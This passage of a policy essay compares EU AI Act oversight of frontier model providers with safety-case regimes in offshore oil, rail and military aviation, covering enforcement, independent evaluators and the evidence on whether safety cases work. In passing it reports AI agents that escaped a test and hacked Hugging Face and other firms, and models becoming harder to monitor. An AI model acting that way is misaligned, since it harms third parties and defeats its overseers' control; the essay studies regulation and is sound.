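2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model. It can do this if the documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk.
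3. Under Article 93, it can request that the provider reduce the risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

Under Article 93, the Commission requests measures from a provider, but a provider that ignores a request can be fined. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, explains that a structured dialogue usually comes before such a request. The provider can offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. In the example, the provider might promise to limit teams to ten agents until it has tested larger ones.

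The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model, as Cornelißen points out. A provider that hides an unfavourable test thus takes a legal risk, even though nobody has to approve its report.

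These powers are considerable, but the model normally stays on sale while the Commission uses them. They are also tied to the EU market, which makes them hard to apply to an unreleased model that escapes from a test. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could simply say it had shut down the model and moved on to another. Pandit wants regulators to clarify which protections they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider fixes a problem.

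### Enforcement since August 2026

The first formal requests, sent on 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, did not consider them simple. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. According to Cornelißen, more than 30 providers received requests, and most of them were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other providers' models.

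On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews, as cited by Constantin. In November, the Commission asked for more. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

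The Commission was assessing the replies by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open as early as that month. The investigations would concern the agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms.

Nearly five months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was still gathering information about it. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Four months is too short to conclude that the new powers do not work, but it is long enough to show that they are a slow way to deal with a model that is already causing harm, unless the Commission is willing to restrict the model first and investigate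 afterwards.

Some of the procedure for a case about a model's Framework or Model Report is also unsettled. The draft regulation on AI Office enforcement proceedings does not settle it, because the draft covers AI systems and not models. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute broadly supports the draft's rules on matters such as access to the Commission's file and time limits for bringing a case, but wants more protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

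### Who checks the evidence

A regulator that reads a document without verifying it relies on someone else to have checked the facts. All three regimes provide for independent checks, but the checks cover different things.

| Checker | What they examine | When the company needs them | If they find a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore verifier | Equipment on which safety depends | Throughout the installation's life | The duty holder must take appropriate action and record it |
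| Rail assessment body | How the company assessed a change, and the result | For every significant change | The company can disagree, with documented reasons |
| External evaluator under the Code | The model's behaviour and capabilities | For each systemic risk, with two exceptions | The provider attaches any available report to the Model Report |
| External security reviewer under the Code | Protection against theft of the model | As one way to check security | The provider attaches any available report to the Model Report |
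| Internal assurance under the Code | Whether the company's risk arrangements are adequate | Continuously, with simpler arrangements for small companies | The supervisory board or a similar body hears about it |

None of these checkers can stop the work on their own authority. The offshore verifier has no legal duties of its own under the rules in HSE's guidance. The operator must run an effective scheme, and inspectors can take action against the operator if its verifier lacks competence or independence.

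#### The exceptions for external evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a provider must have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the independent testing for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It can also proceed without independent evaluators if it started looking early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

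The exception for a failed search is realistic, because few organisations can test, for example, whether a leading model could help with biological weapons. But an offshore operator cannot decide by itself to go ahead without a verifier. A provider's difficulty in finding an evaluator is also not evidence either way about whether its model is safe. Under the exception for similar models, a provider could also release several slightly stronger models in a row without any outside test.

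The AI Office is trying to define which external evaluators count as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the Office presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. Evaluators should know the subject, have the skills to test models, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Some participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial influence. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

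An evaluator will find it difficult to be financially independent of a provider that pays for the test. Offshore companies also pay their verifiers, and the 2015 Regulations focus on whether verifiers would be judging their own work. An evaluator that helped a provider design its hacking tests and then reported on whether they were adequate would be judging its own work, even if the provider didn't pay it.

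#### Security and internal assurance

Appendix 4.5 lists independent external reviews as one way to check that a provider's security meets its goal. A provider can replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective, so an external review is not strictly required. A security reviewer might find that a contractor could copy the model's weights, but would not normally examine whether the model is safe to sell.

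The assurance function under Measure 8.1 is broader because it concerns the company's risk arrangements as a whole. Like an offshore audit, it can be internal. An internal auditor may know the company better than any outside auditor and can follow up a problem for months, but depends on the company for a salary and a career.

The biggest difference from rail is that the Code does not require anyone independent to examine the provider's reasoning. A rail assessment body examines both the process and the conclusion. Under the Code, an external evaluator may run excellent tests without ever seeing how the provider argues from the results that the risk is acceptable. METR checked this kind of reasoning in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, but that review was voluntary.

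### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies have since gone further than the Code requires. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to bank examiners, officials who work inside a bank to supervise it. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

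In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These agreements could fill some of the gaps in the Code. Someone working inside a company can find out whether staff respond to alerts in time, or whether a protection is switched off for contractors, without waiting for the company to report it. The limits on publication are harder to judge from outside. A company has good reason to remove instructions for getting past its filters, but readers cannot tell whether a blank hides a security detail or something embarrassing. A delay matters most just before a release, when a critical finding could still change the decision.

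When independent researchers study a model after its release, the Code (Samwald et al.) lets the provider delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, unless publication would be unusually dangerous.

A public authority can also act on what bank examiners find. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can inform the public and the AI Office, but the companies still decide what to release. A company can also change its mind about voluntary access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, then committed to embedded evaluators a few days later.

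Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, which would make oversight more like bank supervision. The EU would choose the teams, so a provider could not pick a lenient evaluator or one with little time. Martino Lena considers such access necessary but only a first step. Officials would see more evidence earlier, but unless the EU also gave somebody the power to act on it before release, the provider could hear their objections and release the model anyway.

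### Whether a regulator should have to agree first

*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. These include a lack of safety evidence before release, independent verification, and powers to restrict or halt deployment. Britain has no law on the safety of the most advanced models, and its AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation to test them. The Committee warns that this arrangement does not guarantee access to a new model before release, or any action when the Institute and a company disagree about the model's safety.

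The EU has already addressed several of these gaps. Providers must assemble evidence before release, and the Commission can demand access and remove a model from the market. But the Committee thinks the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must have the final say on which risks society should accept. Under the Code, the provider makes that decision first, and the Commission can challenge it later.

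#### The case for a gate

A regulator has most influence before a release. Once thousands of businesses have built products on a model, withdrawing it harms them as well as the provider. Cornelißen advises project managers to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk and to test a fallback. Officials considering a recall will know that it would harm these businesses, and may accept a weak justification that they would have refused before the release.

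The argument is even stronger for published weights, because a provider cannot recall them. The Committee lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap.

A gate also gives a company's commercial staff a reason to want the safety team to start early and do its work properly, because a bad case means no release. The regulator sees how each company argues before the outcome is known, and can raise a weakness it found in one company's case with the next company. The AI Office can already compare Model Reports in this way, but its comments will usually arrive after the model has gone on sale.

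#### Delay, staff and reach

A six-month wait is tolerable for a platform that will operate for thirty years, but a provider may replace its best model within six months. The same wait would keep some models off the market for as long as they would have been useful. It could also keep a more dangerous model in use if the version waiting for approval had better protections.

Delay depends partly on staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit about to receive the new powers had 36 people in July. If ten providers each released three models a year, and each review occupied five officials for two months, reviews would take 25 full-time staff, leaving 11 for incidents, complaints and all other work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160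 supervisory staff by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

But if the AI Office has too few staff to read a Model Report within two months before release, it will also need more than two months after release. If releases don't need its approval, nobody outside the Office notices the backlog.

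A check before release would also miss events such as the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to sell. For this reason, the Committee treats controls on internal use, training and containment as a separate gap. It also points out that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese companies, which are outside British jurisdiction. The EU has the same difficulty, because refusing a release in Europe would not stop a company from running the model in its home country.

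#### False assurance

People may take a regulator's acceptance to mean that a model is safe. HSE tells its inspectors that acceptance does not mean this, but a company's customers are unlikely to have read that guidance. Britain's institute had recognised this danger by 2024, when it said it would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions, as quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

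Testing before release can miss things. In a Commons debate in May 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, Anneliese Dodds said that the institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images. If officials had approved Grok, they would have shared the blame. But the institute had no power to refuse the release, so the case does not show how a body with that power would have performed.

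False assurance is more likely if the regulator approves a model against the provider's own criteria, because the public might think that officials had chosen them. Requiring approval before release would therefore work better if the AI Office could also reject the criteria. Without any such requirement, people can still wrongly assume that a model on sale has passed an official check.

#### Smaller gates

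The older industries suggest two arrangements that need fewer decisions than accepting a full safety case for every model. No named author proposes either for the Code.

The EU could approve each company, as rail regulators do. The AI Office would assess each provider's Framework, including its acceptance criteria, and a provider could not release a model with systemic risk until its Framework was approved. If the Code's chairs were right to expect 5 to 15 providers, the Office would assess at most 15 Frameworks instead of dozens of models. This would address the weakness that providers write their own criteria. Approving Frameworks would not catch a dangerous model from a provider with good procedures, just as a railway's safety certificate does not show that its new signalling works.

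The other option is to adapt the offshore procedure for drilling a well, in which the company gives 21 days' notice and the regulator can object. A provider would send the AI Office the complete Model Report, with all the evidence, three weeks before releasing a model that had reached a new risk tier or whose weights it intended to publish. It could then release the model unless the AI Office objected. The Code could include the earlier deadline, but making an objection binding would probably require a change to the AI Act.

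This would put the burden of a slow regulator back on the public, since the regulator's silence would count as consent. Three weeks is also only 15 business days, fewer than the 20 that Samwald and colleagues consider a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Officials could check whether the provider's argument followed from its evidence but would not have time to repeat the tests.

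## Whether a safety case adds to a management system: the record

Approving Frameworks or Model Reports before release would take up the time of the AI Office's staff and the providers. A separate argument for each model is worth that time only if it prevents harm that a good company-wide management system would not. The offshore industry is the nearest thing to a test, because Britain and the United States each changed their rules after a disaster, but in different ways.

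### The American choice after Macondo

On 20 April 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig lost control of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosions and fire killed 11 people, seriously injured 17 and sank the rig.

American law did not then require offshore companies to have a safety management system. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, traces the history in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). From 1994, the regulator monitored whether companies would adopt an industry standard voluntarily. In 2006, it published a study of 310 incidents that had killed 13 people and injured 97. Most involved weaknesses in hazard analysis, the management of change, the condition of equipment or operating procedures, all of which a management system should cover. In 2009, an operators' association still opposed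 a compulsory rule and compared the proposal to a hurricane, saying both were disruptive and costly to recover from.

In October 2010, the government made the standard compulsory through the Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) rule. The rule did not require an accepted safety case for each installation, although the national commission on the oil spill wanted one, initially for very deep water and other high-risk areas. Macondo is poor evidence for either design because the United States had neither a compulsory management system nor a safety case regime when the well blew out.

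The CSB concluded in 2016 that SEMS was inadequate for preventing major accidents. A company could complete the required activities without reducing any risk. Under the industry standard, companies were supposed to reduce "unacceptable" risks but could decide which risks those were, so the regulator had little basis for objecting. BP's risk matrix for Macondo had covered common problems such as a stuck pipe, but not a blowout. Providers also set their own criteria under the Code, but they at least have to justify them.

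The CSB recommended that each company with primary control over a hazardous operation document how it had reduced every identifiable major risk to as low as reasonably practicable, or to a similar target. This was close to asking for a safety case. On 18 June 2025, the Board closed the recommendation because it considered the regulator's alternative measures acceptable. According to the *Board Action Report* (Messer, 2025), the Board's discussions with the regulator could not substantiate that safety case methods would make the industry safer overall, or that SEMS, properly implemented, would have failed to prevent Macondo.

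The Board found no proof that safety cases work better, but it did not find that they don't work. It also judged that the regulator's measures provided an equivalent level of safety, but it based this judgment on new rules and guidance, not accident rates. The evidence for equivalence is no stronger than the evidence for the original recommendation.

#### Why the two countries are hard to compare

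The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, compared several regimes in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) and revisited the American one in *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). Their findings show that the regimes differ in many ways besides the safety case.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
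| Management system | Compulsory for operators | Compulsory, and each safety case must show that it is adequate |
| Safety case | Not required, though the regulator reviews deepwater plans in a similar way | The regulator must accept one for each installation |
| Contractors | The regulator can apply SEMS only to operators | The regulator can regulate contractors directly |
| Installations | More than 2,000 | Several hundred |
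| Inspections | Short visits at least once a year, some unannounced | Announced visits that may last two or three days |
| Notices issued | 2,400 notices of noncompliance in 2016 | 35 enforcement notices in 2015 |

HSE's inspections and investigations in 2015 found more than 750 cases of noncompliance, but inspectors resolved most of them without a notice, so the last row does not show that British companies followed the rules better. If Britain had fewer major accidents, its inspectors' methods or its powers over contractors might explain the difference just as well as the safety case.

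The American regime also does not rely on a management system alone. The National Academies found that the regulator had long used a process quite similar to a safety case for deepwater operations plans, with "notable success". They thought the regulator could extend this approach, but only with considerably more technical expertise and longer inspections.

The 2023 committee tried to determine whether the risk of a catastrophe in the Gulf had fallen since Macondo. It found the incident trends inconclusive and the data too immature for a numerical estimate, so it relied on its members' judgement. It placed most of the industry near the middle of a five-level scale of how maturely companies managed risk, with considerable improvement over time that it credited partly to SEMS. This is some evidence that a management system rule helps without a safety case for every installation, though regulators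 also tightened the rules on well control in the same years.

Contractors carried out at least 80 percent of offshore work, but the regulator could not require them to follow SEMS. The committee was still concerned about the relationship between operators and contractors, which had failed at Macondo. A British-style safety case would help because the duty holder must show that it manages its contractors satisfactorily. But the United States could also close much of this gap by extending SEMS to contractors.

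*Regulatory approaches* (2017), a journal article comparing the two regimes, likewise found that the available data on major incidents, spills and deaths did not show that either was better.

### Hydrocarbon releases in British waters

An escape of oil or gas, called a hydrocarbon release, can cause a disaster like Piper Alpha if it ignites, so Britain counts these releases as a warning of major accidents. HSE's figures for the last two years, published in the trade body Offshore Energies UK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), show an apparent 27% fall in releases.

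| Type of release | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 0 | 0 |
| Significant | 27 | 19 |
| Minor, reportable under Britain's general accident-reporting rules | 35 | 37 |
| Minor, reportable only under rules from the EU's Offshore Directive | 30 | 11 |
| Total | 92 | 67 |

Most of the fall is in the last category of minor releases. Without that category, the total fell from 62 to 56, or about 10%. The drop in significant releases is more encouraging, but a change of eight in one year could easily be chance. The drop also followed a bad year. HSE (2025) told an offshore advisory committee that releases had risen in 2024, with 29 in the last quarter alone.

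OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) counted 2024 as the fifth year in a row without a major release. None of these figures can show that safety cases produced this good record. The oldest hydrocarbon release figures listed in HSE's *Offshore statistics* start in 1992, the year of the first safety case regulations, so they cover no earlier period for comparison. Every installation came under the regime within a few years, so there is also no group of British platforms without safety cases to compare. HSE took over as regulator and other safety rules changed in the same period. A fall in the number of working platforms could also reduce releases without making any platform safer.

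Major accidents are too rare to show whether a safety case adds to a management system. Suppose that an offshore industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and that a new regime halves the rate to one every 40 years. The chance of 30 years without a disaster is then about 47% under the new regime and 22% under the old one, so such a period would be unsurprising under either.

Norway's regulator tries to address this problem by combining several kinds of incident, such as gas leaks and well control problems, into one weighted indicator. By 2018, it estimated that the risk of a major accident had roughly halved in a decade. The National Academies report that British and Norwegian officials, companies and unions all believed their regimes had reduced the risk, though they acknowledged that they could not easily measure the effect. This agreement carries some weight because the unions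 had been sceptical at first, worrying that companies would write plans that workers could not evaluate.

There is better evidence for an intermediate benefit, that writing the case makes companies look for hazards. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes at length from a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for this. Some organisations had never examined their operations in such a structured way. Vectra found mixed views on whether the regulations improved safety culture, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. But the review covered perceived benefits and disadvantages of the regime, and people who have worked for months on a safety case may overestimate its value.

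Any such benefit may also fade. Thompson and Taylor describe a growing perception that companies now write safety cases to comply with the regulations, although the original purpose was to challenge how companies designed and ran their installations. The number of regulations grew from 17 to 41 between 1992 and 2015, and Thompson and Taylor question whether the additions reduced risk. They do not want to abolish the regime, and they consider it widely accepted that writing a safety case during design makes an installation safer.

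The regime has not eliminated basic failures either. In *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025), HSE warned that it was still finding serious failings in how companies isolate equipment, or seal it off, before anyone works on it. These failings are one of the main causes of oil and gas releases. Poor control of maintenance work also contributed to Piper Alpha, 37 years earlier.

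### Accidents despite a safety case

On 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided with an express, killing 31 people. The 1994 railway regulations then in force required both the train operator and Railtrack, which controlled the track, to hold an accepted safety case.

Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led this one. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years, and Cullen criticised Railtrack for failing to deal with the problem. He also criticised Thames Trains' driver training. These were failures to manage a known hazard from day to day. The accepted safety cases did not prevent them, though we cannot tell from the crash whether railways would have been more dangerous without safety cases.

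The Nimrod failure was worse because the safety case itself was bad. In September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had produced the Nimrod's safety case in 2004 and 2005. The Nimrod Review of 2009, quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), concluded that the safety case was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise".

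Haddon-Cave, who led the review, later listed the wider faults of military safety cases. The people who wrote them had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, allowed too little for its age, and worked without vital input from the people who operated it. Auditors had checked only the process. Haddon-Cave thought the regime had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. If so, a bad safety case can do more harm than none, because it gives people a reason to stop looking for hazards.

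The armed forces nevertheless kept safety cases and tried to improve them. The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, found that many were still just stores of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting the evidence to the claim that the aircraft was safe, according to its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. Equipment teams often wrote them, although safety also depends on training and on how crews use the aircraft. After commissioning research that reported in 2016, the Authority put more emphasis on the argument, the conditions in which crews would fly, and keeping the case up to date throughout an aircraft's life.

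A Model Report could have the fault the Authority found. Cullen's criticism of Railtrack applies more to the Framework. A company can identify a hazard correctly and still do too little about it.

### Leveson's objections and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill when many people were proposing safety cases as the solution for American waters. After studying them, she argued against a safety case regime for the United States in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In a 2014 mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes*, she gave four objections, concerning bias, regulators' expertise, cost and evidence.

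#### Confirmation bias

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson thinks this bias has made most published safety cases incorrect, and that it affects reviewers too. She prefers rules based on past accidents. In a later message, she added that a company following a prescribed process does not choose which information to give the regulator, so it cannot leave out unfavourable evidence.

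Supporters of safety cases take the objection about confirmation bias seriously. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown that producing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who develop safety case methods, call the risk credible. They reject other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development.

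The most direct reply came from Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop the British offshore regime at HSE and later the Australian one. He agrees that the bias is important, and says this is why both countries rely on a regulator to challenge each case rigorously. He adds that prescriptive rules rest on an unproven assumption of their own, that anyone who follows them will be safe.

Leveson is right that a fixed test leaves a company less room to select its evidence. The Code has some such requirements, including reporting all relevant evaluation results and random samples of outputs. But somebody still has to choose which tests to require, and there is no record of decades of accidents with leading AI models to base the rules on. Wilkinson's reply is also weaker for Model Reports than for offshore cases, because no independent reviewer has to challenge a provider's reasoning before release.

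#### Expertise and cost

A regulator that lets companies choose their own arguments has to understand every kind of argument they might use. Leveson doubts that enough people could do this well, or that they would accept government pay. She recalls a European regulator who relied on companies' probability calculations because their systems had become too complex for officials to understand. She asked how the regulator could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, and got no answer.

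She also reported that Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore installations and Britain had roughly as many inspectors as rigs, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. By 2016, the United States had about 120 inspectors for just over 2,000 installations, but the gap was still wide.

Wilkinson and Leveson largely agree that a regime needs good regulators, though Wilkinson criticises Leveson's 2011 paper for giving them too little attention. Wilkinson wants governments to pay for an effective regulator, while Leveson expects that in the United States they won't, which would leave oversight inadequate. For the AI Office, this objection about funding is more serious than the one about bias. Britain charges offshore companies for the time HSE spends on their safety cases, which is one way to pay for a regulator's staff.

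#### Whether it works

Leveson's last objection is that few objective studies exist, and she argues that supporters of safety cases should produce some before asking countries to change their laws. She points out that two of the safest American programmes, civil aviation and the Navy's submarine safety programme, use prescriptive methods rather than safety cases.

Wilkinson replies that the submarines belong to one organisation and come in a few similar classes, whereas many companies run offshore installations of very different designs. Civil aviation is a disputed example, because the Military Aviation Authority considers that it does use the principles of a safety case, though the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make separate arguments. Whether aviation is evidence against safety cases therefore depends on how narrowly one defines them.

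The 2011 paper also said that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this and considered it inconsistent with the published North Sea data. But he conceded that rigorous studies are scarce and it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented an accident.

Habli and colleagues give the best reply to the demand for proof, which is that most safety activities lack it too. *Summary Assessment*, the last chapter of the National Academies' 2018 book, supports this, saying that systematic research is lacking on which types of regulation work and under which conditions. The missing evidence is a reason not to promise that a safety case will reduce accidents by any particular amount. It doesn't justify preferring a management system on its own, because nobody has proved the value of that approach either.

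### How AI companies' frameworks score

For AI, researchers have begun to evaluate the first tier, the company-wide documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

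The assessment used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each company was scored from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% meant that its framework did not mention the subject, and 50% meant that it treated the subject moderately, with important gaps. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the four areas and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency.

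The study's 2026 update gives overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
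| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Companies did best on procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. But all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate when making these decisions, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown kinds of risk. Seven frameworks contained nothing on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

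The gap between the median and the ceiling is largest for governance, which suggests that companies could improve quickly in this area by copying one another. The researchers note that other industries also already have established practices to follow. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where even the best existing methods scored only 39%.

#### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written rather than what they did. A company with good private procedures and a vague document would score badly, and one that broke detailed promises would score well. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. The criteria also measure whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, so a company could score well for a threshold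 set too high to prevent harm.

Scoring involves judgement, although the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, as the researchers disclose.

The frameworks they scored may not be the ones that providers send to the AI Office. For Anthropic, they used the May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy because they considered it more comprehensive than the separate compliance framework the company published in December. They did not assess the February 2026 version of the policy. A Framework that follows the Code should also fill several of the gaps they found, since it has to justify its acceptance criteria, allocate responsibility for risk and record the reasons for changes. The scores therefore show how far many companies had to go, but not whether they have since complied with the Code.

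The framework scores show that a Model Report may have a weak foundation. A provider that has not defined how much risk it tolerates will struggle to explain why a model's risks are acceptable, however thoroughly it has tested the model. But even a perfect framework score would not show that any given model was safe.

### Why Model Reports have no comparable record

Nobody has produced a similar set of scores for the Code's Model Reports. Stelling and colleagues left out model cards because they vary in depth, even between models from the same company, and because they may describe what a company did once rather than what it has committed to keep doing. Outsiders also cannot score the full Model Reports, because the Code requires providers to publish at most a summary.

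Scores would in any case measure the quality of the documents, not whether they prevent harm. To find that out, researchers would need to compare incidents involving models with good Model Reports and incidents involving similar models without them. That would be difficult because the Code is less than 18 months old, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules only since August 2026. There are also few providers, their models change within months, and the companies that write the best reports may be the most careful in other ways. The worst outcomes are rare, as they are in the offshore industry, and with perhaps 15 AI providers, a clear trend would take even longer to emerge.

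Britain's hydrocarbon figures suggest a more realistic starting point. They count smaller events that could have led to a disaster and sort them by severity. The National Academies recommend that regulators and companies collect such data where catastrophes are too rare to measure, but warn that the data may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to serve as a legal target. Providers already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. If the Office also collected near misses, such as an agent escaping from a test without doing damage, it could classify them by severity and publish the totals.

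It would also need a measure of how much people use each model, because a model with a hundred times as many users will usually have more incidents even if it is safer. The Office could then check whether each incident involved a hazard that the provider had identified in its Model Report, one it had identified but controlled badly, or one it had missed. A badly controlled hazard would point to the same weakness as at Ladbroke Grove, and a missed hazard to the same weakness as in the Nimrod case.
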